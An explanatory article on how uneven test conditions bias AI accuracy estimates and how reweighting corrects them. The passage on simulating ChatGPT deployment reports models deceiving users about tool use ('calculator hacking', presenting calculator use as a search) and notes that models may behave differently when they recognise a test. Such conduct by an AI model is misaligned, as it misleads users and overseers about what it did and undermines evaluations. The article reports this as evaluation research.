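# How uneven test conditions bias estimates of an AI system's accuracy, and how to correct them

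## What an accuracy figure averages over

Accuracy is the share of test cases that an AI system gets right. Most systems do better on some kinds of case than on others. A camera system detects pedestrians more easily at noon than on a wet night, and a language model usually answers better in English than in Swahili. Overall accuracy therefore depends both on how well the system does on each kind of case and on how often each kind appears in the test. If those proportions differ from the ones in later use, the measured accuracy can be far from the accuracy users will get, even if the grading has no errors. Polls have the same problem when they sample too many people of one kind, and much of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from survey statistics.

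### Conditions

A *condition* is a kind of test case that a tester can tell apart from other kinds, such as rain at night or a question in Swahili. The *per-condition accuracy*, written aₖ for condition k, is the share of cases in that condition that the system gets right.

Accuracy can differ greatly between conditions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors to locate cars and people in camera images, using only clear daytime scenes, and then tested them on scenes with bad weather or darkness. One detector, YOLO11m, found 55% of the people in clear daylight, 42% in rain and 36% at night. The clear scenes come from one dataset and the others from a second, and the two probably differ in other ways too, which may account for some of the drop.

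In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same questions in English and in other languages. On average, accuracy was 1.8 percentage points lower in Spanish than in English, and 7.3 points lower in Swahili. But the drop can vary widely between models. In Tamil, it was between 13.6 and 17.8 points for eight models that share the base model Qwen3.8, and between 2.9 and 5.7 for the other 17. All 25 models are within about four points of each other in English, so a test with many Tamil questions could easily rank them differently.

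Testers have to judge how finely to divide the cases, since a condition such as "rain" covers both drizzle and downpour. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a report on testing systems such as obstacle detectors for trains, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes splitting conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within each one. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically, and settles for as fine a division as they can manage.

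### Two careful testers, two figures

The same report gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs. Long experience has shown that it recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its maker wants to guarantee a customer 90% accuracy, and the customer hires two experienced testers to check. Each collects 1,000 pictures. The first tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, can expect 855 + 85 = 940 right answers, and reports 94%, which meets the guarantee. The second uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, can expect 95 + 765 = 860 right answers, and reports 86%, which does not.

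Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs. Wiesbrock calculates that 1,000 random pictures of the two animals would show about 571 cats and 429 dogs, and that the program would get 90.7% of them right, which narrowly meets the guarantee. Either tester could have reached that figure from the pictures already collected by weighting the cat and dog results by Germany's ratio of cats to dogs.

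The arithmetic is the same for any test. The *test mix* is the share of the tested cases that falls in each condition, qₖ for condition k. The *naive accuracy* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of cases tested. Multiplying a condition's share by the accuracy observed in it gives that condition's correct answers as a fraction of all the cases, and adding up these fractions gives all the correct answers:

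naive accuracy = q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + q₃a₃ + …

Naive accuracy is a weighted average, in which some values count for more than others, though people often think of it as unweighted. Nobody chose its weights, which come from whatever mix of conditions the test happened to contain.

The *target mix* is the share that each condition has in the population, or the weighting, that someone wants the figure to describe. With tₖ for those shares, the quantity to estimate is

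target accuracy = t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + t₃a₃ + …

In the example, the target mix is four sevenths cats and three sevenths dogs. The right mix depends on what the accuracy figure is for, so we can't choose it by arithmetic.

### Benchmarks have a mix too

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions on which many developers compare their systems, also has a mix of questions, even though its makers put it together deliberately. MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark for language models, covers 57 subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses 13,232 questions from 56 of these subjects, including 1,534 on professional law and 895 on moral scenarios. Those two subjects account for 18% of the weight in the naive accuracy on that set. If all 56 subjects had equal weight, these two would account for less than 4%.

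In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen3.8-27B on 253,674 questions from Taiwan's national examinations, covering 148 subjects. It scored 97–98% in clinical medicine, 43–50% in a group of legal subjects, and 82.19% overall. Averaging the same per-subject accuracies with nearly equal weights for the subjects gave 80.1%. The overall figure changed by only about two points, despite the much larger gap between medicine and law, because the new weights moved influence from subjects with many questions to subjects with few, and accuracy differs less between those two groups. Subjects with at least 2,000 questions average 85.5%, and those with fewer than 500 average 77.4%. A different mix shifts the overall figure only to the extent that the conditions that gain weight differ in accuracy from those that lose it.

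Even the choice of what to count as one case affects how results are weighted. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), graders check each answer against several assertions. Averaging over all assertions gives more weight to questions with more of them, while averaging within each question first weights all questions equally. The three models in the comparison score about three points higher with the second method.

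### A pedestrian detector and a city

Nobody knows a real system's exact accuracy under each condition. The example below uses invented accuracies, which make it easier to see how an estimate goes wrong.

A company has a pedestrian detector in its cars. A case is one pedestrian in front of a car, and the detector gets it right if it reports that person. False alarms don't count. The only conditions are clear daylight, rain by day (called "rain" from here on) and rain at night. The company has a log of cases from ordinary driving. A city now wants to use the detector, and rain and rain at night each make up a far larger share of cases there than in the log.

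| Condition | Detector's accuracy | Share in the road log | Share in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.98 | 90% | 60% |
| Rain | 0.85 | 8% | 25% |
| Rain at night | 0.60 | 2% | 15% |

As the log grows, its naive accuracy settles at

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.962.

The city's mix is the target mix, and the target accuracy is

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.8905.

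Equal weights for the three conditions would give 0.81. All three figures are correct averages of the same three accuracies.

The difference looks more serious as a count of misses. The detector misses 38 of every 1,000 pedestrians in the log's mix of conditions, but about 110 of every 1,000 in the city. Sixty of the city misses are pedestrians out in the rain at night, conditions that make up only 2% of the log's cases.

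### Cases that occur and cases that a tester chooses

The figure of 0.962 is an *observational estimate*, meaning that it comes from cases that arose on their own, in proportions nobody chose. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses real records of this type. California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, which occur when the automated system gives up control or a human driver takes it back. Companies may choose different routes, vehicles and surroundings, so a disengagement rate reflects the conditions as well as the car. The state's motor vehicle department does not present the reports as a comparison between companies, though they are easy to read that way.

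Chatbot logs add a further complication because people grade only some of the conversations. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) notes that a conversation often reaches a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. The graded conversations are therefore usually not a probability sample, in which every case has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Their mix can differ even from that of the full log.

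In a *designed test*, the tester decides beforehand how many cases to take from each condition and draws them at random within it. This requires less than the designed experiment of statistics textbooks, in which the researcher applies a treatment (Buchanan 2023, *Observational Studies vs. Designed Experiments*). Someone testing the detector can sample rainy cases without controlling the weather. Penn State's *Research Study Design* distinguishes random sampling, the selection of cases from a population by chance, from randomization, the random assignment of units to conditions. Estimating accuracy requires random sampling, while random assignment would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the rain itself causes the misses.

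A designed test can still have the wrong mix of conditions. With equal numbers from the three conditions, the detector's naive accuracy would settle at 0.81, which is slightly further from the city's 0.8905 than the log's 0.962 is. But the tester would know the mix and have enough cases in every condition to reweight the results for a different one.

### Bias and random error

If the company publishes the naive accuracy of the first 1,000 cases in its log, that figure will differ from the city's 0.8905 partly by chance and partly because of where the cases came from.

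Luck produces *random error*. Lane, in *Sampling Distribution of p*, explains it with an election in which 60% of voters prefer one candidate. A random sample of ten voters will often contain five or seven supporters of that candidate instead of six. The *standard error* measures this scatter: it is the standard deviation of the estimate over many repeated samples of the same size. For a proportion a from n independent cases, it is

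standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n).

For the ten voters that comes to 0.155. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every test score, and gives the usual 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the detector gets 962 of 1,000 logged cases right, the standard error is 0.006 and the interval runs from 0.950 to 0.974. With 9,620 right out of 10,000, the interval shrinks to 0.958–0.966.

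Both intervals lie well above 0.8905, and the larger log only makes the company more confident in a figure that is wrong for the city. The remaining gap is *sampling bias*, the difference between the target accuracy and the value an estimate would settle on with unlimited data, when the way cases entered the test causes that difference. Here it is 0.962 − 0.8905 = 0.0715, or 7.15 percentage points. Penn State's course notes on clinical trials compare bias to a badly calibrated instrument that always reads too high, so averaging more readings does not reduce the error.

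In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026), Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues found both kinds of error in an experiment with real recordings. They measured a classifier's accuracy on 1,620 labelled recordings from 15 kinds of place, then tried to estimate that figure from smaller subsets, repeating each trial 500 times. Estimates from random subsets were close to the full-set accuracy on average but varied widely between draws. Estimates were substantially biased when the researchers chose subsets by methods for finding useful training examples, such as taking the recordings on which the classifier was least certain.

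The company can work out a standard error from its log alone, but to work out the bias it also needs to know the city's mix. Teaching notes from the University of Texas at Austin quote the statistician Herbert Weisberg: "bias cannot be assessed without external knowledge of the world". The bias is relative to that mix, so 0.962 would be the right answer for a buyer whose roads had the same proportions as the log.

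The standard error can also be unreliable, because its formula assumes that cases are independent, and those in a road log seldom are. On one wet evening, on one badly lit street, the detector may miss dozens of pedestrians for the same reason. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was about three times as large when the calculation allowed for the grouping of questions by passage.

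The formula also applies to each condition separately, but a single condition may have few cases. Of the log's first 1,000 cases, about 20 are from rainy nights. If the detector gets 12 of them right, the standard error is 0.11 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.81. This interval is rough because Lane's rule of thumb requires more than ten expected cases of each outcome, and the detector misses only eight.

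## Deciding which mix of conditions the figure should describe

Sampling bias is relative to the target mix, so whoever produces an accuracy figure has to choose the target before asking whether the test was fair. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same argument about harm rates, the share of prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. The rate depends on the model and on how testers try to provoke harmful answers, which threats they have in mind, how they score the answers and how they sample the prompts, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

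### Five possible targets

At least five targets are defensible for the pedestrian detector. One requires the extra assumption that a miss in the rain at night does three times as much harm as any other miss, because the driver is less likely to see the person in time.

| Target | Weight of clear daylight | Weight of rain | Weight of rain at night | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's present roads | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.962 |
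| The city | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.8905 |
| Equal weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.81 |
| The city, weighted by harm | 46% | 19% | 35% | 0.823 |
| The worst condition alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |

The current deployment's mix of conditions is the right one for questions about current users, such as how many pedestrians the company's cars missed last year. The log already has this mix, so its naive accuracy needs no correction. A buyer needs the new deployment's mix, which is harder to determine because the cases haven't happened yet.

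Equal weights make sense when nobody knows how people will use the system, or when a developer is looking for weaknesses and wants rare conditions to count. But the resulting figure depends on how someone drew up the list of conditions. If the company splits rain at night into lit and unlit streets, and the detector finds 60% of pedestrians on both, the equally weighted figure falls from 0.81 to 0.7575 even though the detector works as well as before. The city's figure would not change, because the two new conditions would share the old one's 15% weight.

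Weighting by stakes follows the usual definition of risk, which Wiesbrock gives as the probability of a failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences. Each condition's weight is its share multiplied by the harm that a miss does there, divided by the total of these products so that the weights add up to one. The resulting 0.823 means that the detector's misses do about 18% of the harm that would follow if it missed every pedestrian. It is no longer the share of pedestrians that the detector reports. The factor of three is a judgement, so a reader who disagrees with it needs to see the unweighted figure as well.

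Some requirements apply to each group separately, so an average can't show that a system meets them. Wiesbrock imagines a system that has to detect people on railway tracks and may miss at most one in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, and Wiesbrock counts it as a pass, even though the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. German constitutional law forbids disadvantaging people because of their race, so Wiesbrock concludes that the system has to meet the limit in every group.

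Even then, someone has to choose a mix of the other conditions. To test one group, Wiesbrock holds skin colour fixed and lets the weather, the light and everything else vary as they do for people in that group. Accuracy in the worst condition is also hard to measure if that condition is rare, as with rain at night, where the log gave a wide interval. And the worst accuracy depends on how finely the conditions are divided, since splitting them further can lower it but never raise it.

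### Replaying real conversations

When the question is how often something will happen in ordinary use, the natural mix is the obvious choice. Before each release, for example, OpenAI needs to know how often people will see the new model misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of replies with each misbehaviour directly as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model was out, they ran the same graders on its real replies and compared the resulting rates with the forecasts.

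The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with reasoning models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The simulation was compared with what OpenAI calls challenging prompts, real prompts that it had collected because earlier models misbehaved on them. Those prompts also come from users, but their mix is heavily tilted towards failures. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. OpenAI has challenging prompts for only nine kinds of misbehaviour, all of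 them forbidden content, so over three releases the comparison covers at most 27 changes. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the changes that large.

It was less good at predicting the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, an error of a factor of 21.

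A much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the simpler forecast was hard to beat. The simulation did better on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

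To measure how much of the error came from using the old model's mix of conversations, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and to conversations from its own. With the model and the set-up held constant, the estimates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service. For this release, at least, the previous deployment's mix was a usable substitute for the next one's.

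The target in this study is only part of what people do with ChatGPT. The researchers left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, other companies' software and the coding tool Codex. They also left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. A law firm that wants to upload contracts can therefore learn little about its own use from these rates.

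Real conversations are also less likely to look like tests to a model. Models can often recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and close to 100% of those from conventional tests.

The natural mix is a poor choice for studying very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and keeps its targeted tests for rare but severe risks. Kaur shows that when failures are rare, a test that finds none is weak evidence of how rare they are. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, that result is 0.77 times as likely with a true harm rate of one in 1,000 as with a rate of one in 2,000, so it barely helps to tell the two rates apart.

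### A balanced sample that misled its makers

A balanced test set has the same number of cases from every condition, so its naive accuracy weights every condition equally, even if that isn't the intended weighting. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) had this problem. The study used MedGemma-27b-it, a medical model that reads images and text, to sort small images of colorectal tissue into nine types, and varied the answer format. Some of the tests used balanced samples of 1,800 images, 200 of each type, but in the full datasets the frequencies of the types differ from equal shares by up to a factor of four.

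One of their measures shows how well a hospital would do if it trusted only the answers in which the model was most confident. It is the average of the accuracies on the most confident 1% of answers, the most confident 2%, and so on up to the whole set. With one prompt, the model had to give a probability for each of the nine types and no other text. The measure for that prompt was 0.1828 on the balanced sample from one clinical centre and 0.3184 on that centre's remaining 4,921 images. The balanced sample contained more of the types on which this prompt failed.

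Removing 200 images of every type leaves the remainder somewhat short of the rare types, which probably widens the gap a little. But plain accuracy still differs clearly between the balanced sample (19.7%) and the centre's full dataset (27.2%). The balanced sample therefore made this prompt look worse, although Sinhal and colleagues write that it understated how badly the prompt did.

The conclusion that reversed was that asking for a ranked list of the three most likely types gives higher accuracy than asking for a single answer with a confidence. The ranked list was about 4.9 percentage points more accurate on a balanced sample, but 2.6 points less accurate on the full validation set of about 10,000 images from which that sample came. At the other centre, it stayed ahead on the full dataset by 6.9 points. The researchers had presented the ranked list's advantage as a secondary headline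 result and had to drop it. They now check any result from a balanced sample at natural frequencies before describing it as a property of the model.

That rule is sensible for a figure about tissue images as they naturally occur. But the "natural" frequencies here are those of two published image collections, and a hospital's own slides may have different ones. A pathologist who worries mainly about missed cancers also has a good reason to weight by stakes instead of frequency.

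### Greetings and trick questions

Sometimes the people running a test don't want the natural mix even when they have it. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Many newcomers just type a greeting. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) announced that the site would keep at most 25 copies of each of its roughly 1,000 most common prompts, most of them greetings in various languages. This removed about 8.6% of the votes. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024, reports that variations of "hi" made up 2.1% of the data and confirms that the final rankings leave out the surplus copies.

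The greetings are real traffic, so removing them makes the test mix less like what visitors type. But the site's operators want to rank models by how well they handle varied requests, and a vote on two replies to "hello" is little help with that. A company choosing a model to greet customers might prefer to keep the greetings.

Visitors also behave in ways they probably wouldn't when using a chatbot for work. When a new model appears, many of them try questions that models are known to get wrong, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". Arena found a large drop in the share of new prompts in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and many of the most common prompts on those days were versions of the strawberry question. Even an accurate log of one site's traffic can therefore be a poor guide to how people use chatbots elsewhere.

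The 2024 announcement also added a separate ranking for hard prompts. Li and colleagues had a language model label over a million prompts by seven criteria, including whether they were specific, required specialist knowledge or involved solving a problem. About 20% met at least six criteria and were classed as hard. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was roughly level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall, but fell well behind it on the hard ones. The hard-prompt ranking is more useful to someone who wants help with difficult work, even though about 80% of prompts on the site fall outside that category.

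### Whether users meet the weak spots more or less often

Equal weights can overstate or understate a system's accuracy, depending on how common its hard conditions are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) works out a case in which they overstate it. The paper places all possible tasks along a line. The AI system has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so its errors are larger in the middle of long gaps.

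His simplest version is a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the longer spans are more dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. A person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, and so experiences an average of

0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A walker who could tolerate anything under 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the engineer's average but reject it based on their own. The averages differ because the engineer weights every span equally, while the walker weights each span by its length. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In Gans's full model, where the known points lie at random along the line, the average gap and the expected squared error that a user meets are both exactly twice their plain averages. Adding known points shrinks the gaps but doesn't change that ratio.

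The result assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Gans offers no measurements of what people ask, and if they mostly bring tasks the system already knows well, they will meet its weak spots less often than an equal-weight average suggests. For example, the pedestrian detector's equally weighted accuracy is 0.81, below the city's 0.8905, because the city has fewer pedestrians in the rain at night than in clear daylight.

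*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much its results depended on its mix of cases. Twelve language models judged how urgently people needed medical care, on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department at once. The 527 cases with a single clear answer came from five sources, and half were emergencies. Models tend to do best on emergencies, so every model's accuracy fell when the four levels counted equally. Leaving out one source at a time changed individual scores by up to 13.5 percentage points.

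The rankings were steadier. Claude Opus 4.7 came first and Llama 3.3 70B last under every mix they tried, and leaving out any of the three smallest sources moved no model by more than one place. The largest change came when they left out a set of posts from a medical forum on Reddit. GPT-5-mini, the second most accurate model on those posts, fell from third place to eighth. A benchmark's mix may therefore matter little to someone who only wants to know which model is best, but a great deal to someone choosing between mid-ranked models or quoting an accuracy. Linzmayer and colleagues say that their overall accuracy describes the cases they published, not any group of real users.

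Their benchmark also shows that when the conditions are defined by the right answer, equal weights can reward a model for overusing one answer. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were right on nearly all the cases that called for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but only because they gave that answer most of the time. Equal weighting raises the weight of these cases from 15% to 25%, which gives the models more credit for this habit.

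### Listing the conditions and finding their shares

Once the target is clear, the next step is to list the conditions and give each a share. If the system or a similar one is already in use, its logs are the natural place to start. The shares will depend on whether messages or conversations are counted. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages, so a conversation with 20 eligible messages had 20 times the chance of being in the sample that a conversation with one had. The shares also depend on the period the logs cover. A long period includes all seasons, while a recent one is closer to the use that the figure is meant to describe. In their data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within one model's time in service than between one model and the next. They conclude that recent conversations might have been the better choice, but they are cautious because OpenAI also adjusted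 the models' instructions during those periods.

The city in the example has no such log, because the detector hasn't been used there. It does have official statistics, but these often count something other than test cases. Suppose its records show that clear daylight accounts for 50% of driving hours, rain by day for 25% and rain at night for 25%. With those shares as the target mix, the accuracy would be 0.8525. But a case is a pedestrian in front of a car, not an hour of driving. If a car meets 12 pedestrians an hour in clear daylight, 10 in rain and 6 in rain at night, then an average hour brings

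0.50 × 12 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 6 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 10 pedestrians.

The shares are therefore 60%, 25% and 15%, as in the city's mix, and the accuracy is 0.8905.

Statistics also tend to give the share of each feature separately, but a target mix needs the share of each combination. In the city, 40% of cases involve rain and 15% occur at night. Every night in this simplified city is wet, so rain at night makes up 15% of cases, but multiplying the two shares would give only 6%. Multiplication is right only when the features are independent.

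### A probability model of the operating domain

When there are many features, nobody can look up the share of every combination. Wiesbrock proposes building a probability model of the whole *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. The model starts from a list of everything that can occur in that domain, which for an automatic train includes the track, signals, road crossings, weather and people. Each item has properties, and each property has a small number of possible classes. For example, wind can be strong, moderate, weak or calm, and a stretch of track can be more or less sharply curved. This report calls each possible combination of classes a condition.

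The next step is to attach probabilities. A standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which properties depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each property given the ones it depends on. The tables soon become too large to fill in or keep up to date. Wiesbrock therefore asks the modeller only for the overall distribution of each property and a simple description of how the properties depend on one another. For example, regional railway lines have more and tighter curves than high-speed lines, and fewer pedestrians are out on rainy days. An algorithm then fills in the tables. Four classes of wind, five of temperature and three of rainfall make 60 combinations, but the modeller supplies only 12 shares, one for each class, and the main dependencies.

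Testers can draw cases at random from the model, or use its probabilities to weight results they already have. The customer can also read the model and object if it includes too little snow. If measurements exist, anyone can compare them with the model's shares and correlations. If not, the accuracy figure applies to the railway as the modeller imagines it, which may differ from the real one in ways that nobody notices. Wiesbrock argues that a rough model is still better than none, and reports experiments in which even rough models did much better than combinatorial testing. That method covers many combinations of features with few tests, regardless of how often each combination occurs.

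Testing with representative cases was already an idea in conventional software, although Wiesbrock calls the need for them "genuinely new" in AI. Software engineers have long used *operational profiles*, which list the operations a program performs in use and the probability of each. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories explained in a 1993 article how to build one, starting with groups of customers and working down through types of user, modes of the system and functions to individual operations. Testers then choose operations with those probabilities, so that the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate in use. Building a profile is harder for an AI system, mainly because its inputs are so varied. Nobody has a complete list of the scenes a camera might record, whereas a telephone exchange has a list of operations.

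### When to stop dividing

Wiesbrock's rule is to split conditions until the cases within each are about equally hard, because a target mix can correct the shares of the conditions but not the mix of cases within each one. Suppose the detector's accuracy of 0.85 in rain is an average of 0.89 in drizzle and 0.77 in downpours, and two thirds of the rainy cases in the log are drizzle. In a city where two thirds of the rainy cases are downpours, its accuracy in rain would be 0.81. An estimate for that city that used the log's 0.85 would be wrong even if it gave rain the correct weight.

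Finer conditions, though, leave fewer cases in each group. Splitting the 20 or so rainy-night cases in the log's first 1,000 by heavy and light rain, and again by lit and unlit streets, would leave about five in each group, too few to estimate an accuracy. Each new condition also needs its own share in the target mix, and the city may not know how many of its pedestrians are on unlit streets in heavy rain.

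The rule is stricter than this purpose requires. Leaving a condition whole causes no bias if its parts are equally hard, or if they occur in the same proportions in the test and in the target. The company should split rain into drizzle and downpour if the city's rain is heavier than the rain it logged. If the proportions of drizzle and downpour are the same in the city and the log, 0.85 is the right accuracy for rain in both, even though the detector does much better in drizzle.

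## Calculating the bias, and why more tests do not remove it

Once someone has chosen a target mix, the bias of a naive accuracy follows by subtraction. With unlimited data the naive accuracy settles at the sum of qₖaₖ, and the target accuracy is the sum of tₖaₖ, so

bias = (q₁ − t₁)a₁ + (q₂ − t₂)a₂ + (q₃ − t₃)a₃ + …

For the pedestrian detector and the city, this gives

0.30 × 0.98 − 0.17 × 0.85 − 0.13 × 0.60 = 0.294 − 0.1445 − 0.078 = 0.0715.

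The formula leaves out any further error from differences within a condition, such as heavier rain in the city.

The separate terms are hard to interpret, since the largest belongs to clear daylight, where the detector works best. It is easier to think of the log as the city's mix with some of its weight in the wrong place. Clear daylight has 30 percentage points too much, of which 17 belong to rain and 13 to rain at night. The detector is 13 points more accurate in clear daylight than in rain, and 38 points more accurate than in rain at night. The misplaced weight therefore adds

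0.17 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.38 = 0.0221 + 0.0494 = 0.0715,

and about 70% of the bias comes from the shortage of rainy nights.

By the same reasoning, a tester who knows the accuracies only roughly can still put an upper limit on the bias. It can't exceed the misplaced weight multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the best and worst conditions, here 0.30 × 0.38 = 0.114. If that gap is wide, even a small difference in mix can cause a large bias. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) tests the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of photographs with artificial defects such as blur and noise. The classifier got 24.7% of the images wrong under a slight change in brightness and 93.0% wrong under heavy impulse noise. Misplacing a tenth of the weight between those two conditions would change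 its estimated accuracy by 6.8 percentage points.

### When the bias is zero

The bias is zero if the test mix equals the target mix, because every term in the formula is then zero. It is also zero if the system is equally accurate in all conditions, because the surpluses and shortages of weight sum to zero.

The bias is also zero when the differences in mix are unrelated to accuracy, that is, when qₖ − tₖ and aₖ are uncorrelated across the conditions. A log with 70% clear daylight, 9.8% rain and 20.2% rain at night has quite a different mix from the city, but the detector's naive accuracy on it would still settle at exactly 0.8905, because the extra easy cases offset the extra hard ones. Giving the Taiwanese examination subjects equal weights came fairly close to this balance.

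Such a cancellation is unreliable because it holds only for a particular set of accuracies. If an update raised the detector's accuracy in rain at night from 0.60 to 0.80, its naive accuracy on the same log would overstate its accuracy in the city by about one percentage point.

### Which direction the bias usually takes

The bias is positive when the test contains too many of the cases that the system handles well. This happens often, because developers tend to collect training data and test data in the same way. Cars on ordinary roads record mostly clear daylight, so a detector's training and test sets, both drawn from these recordings, contain few rainy nights.

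Language models also tend to do worse on rare material. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a benchmark that sorts words by frequency, found that accuracy dropped sharply from the most frequent words to the rarest, although the models still did better than chance on words that occur only once. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, reports that larger models have improved average performance but failures on infrequent, specialised and cultural knowledge persist. A test of mostly common material would show the improvement and miss most of these failures.

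But the frequency of a condition in the training data is not enough to predict the system's accuracy in that condition. In a pilot study, *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) from Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained several classical machine-learning algorithms on one public dataset to examine what happens when some combinations of features are much more common than others. Performance sometimes rose with the imbalance and sometimes fell, and the usual measures of feature importance did not predict the effect. They also observed that adding more data may not remove the effects of the imbalance. This is a small study of simple algorithms, but it is a good reason to measure the accuracy in each condition instead of guessing it from the training data.

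Other tests make a system look worse than it is. Logs that consist mainly of complaints have this effect, as do OpenAI's challenging prompts if someone mistakes them for ordinary traffic. For the city, testing the detector on equal numbers of examples from its three conditions gives a bias of −0.0805.

### Squared bias and variance

Any one estimate misses the target accuracy by the bias plus a random error. The random error averages zero over repeated tests, so when we square the total and take the average, the product of the two parts drops out. What remains is

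mean squared error = bias² + variance,

where the variance is the square of the standard error. For the detector's log, with n independent cases, this is

mean squared error = 0.0715² + 0.962 × 0.038/n = 0.00511 + 0.0366/n.

Only the second term contains n. It is the smaller of the two from the eighth case onwards, so the data the company collects after that reduces only the smaller part of the error. The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error. The last column gives the number of pedestrians a tester would have to draw at random from the city to get the same typical error.

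| Cases in the log | Standard error | Typical error, including bias | Random city cases with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.094 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.074 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.072 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0715 | 19 |

The last column gives effective sample sizes. Accuracy measured on n pedestrians drawn at random from the city has a mean squared error of 0.8905 × 0.1095/n, or 0.0975/n, which equals the squared bias when n is about 19. However long the log becomes, its naive accuracy is no better an estimate for the city than the accuracy measured on 19 randomly chosen pedestrians.

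An estimate from 19 random cases is typically off by about seven points, but someone with so few cases would report a wide interval and know that the figure was rough. The company's 95% interval, however, has narrowed to 0.961–0.963 after 100,000 cases, well above the city's 0.8905. Adding random city cases keeps improving the estimate, and with 1,000 of them the standard error would be about one point.

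Even an incomplete correction can help a lot, because the largest effective sample size the log can reach is inversely proportional to the square of the bias. Halving the bias quadruples this limit. With a bias of one point, the limit would be 975 random cases instead of 19.

Correlated cases make the variance larger than this formula gives, but the squared bias still remains when the variance has gone.

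### Meng's identity

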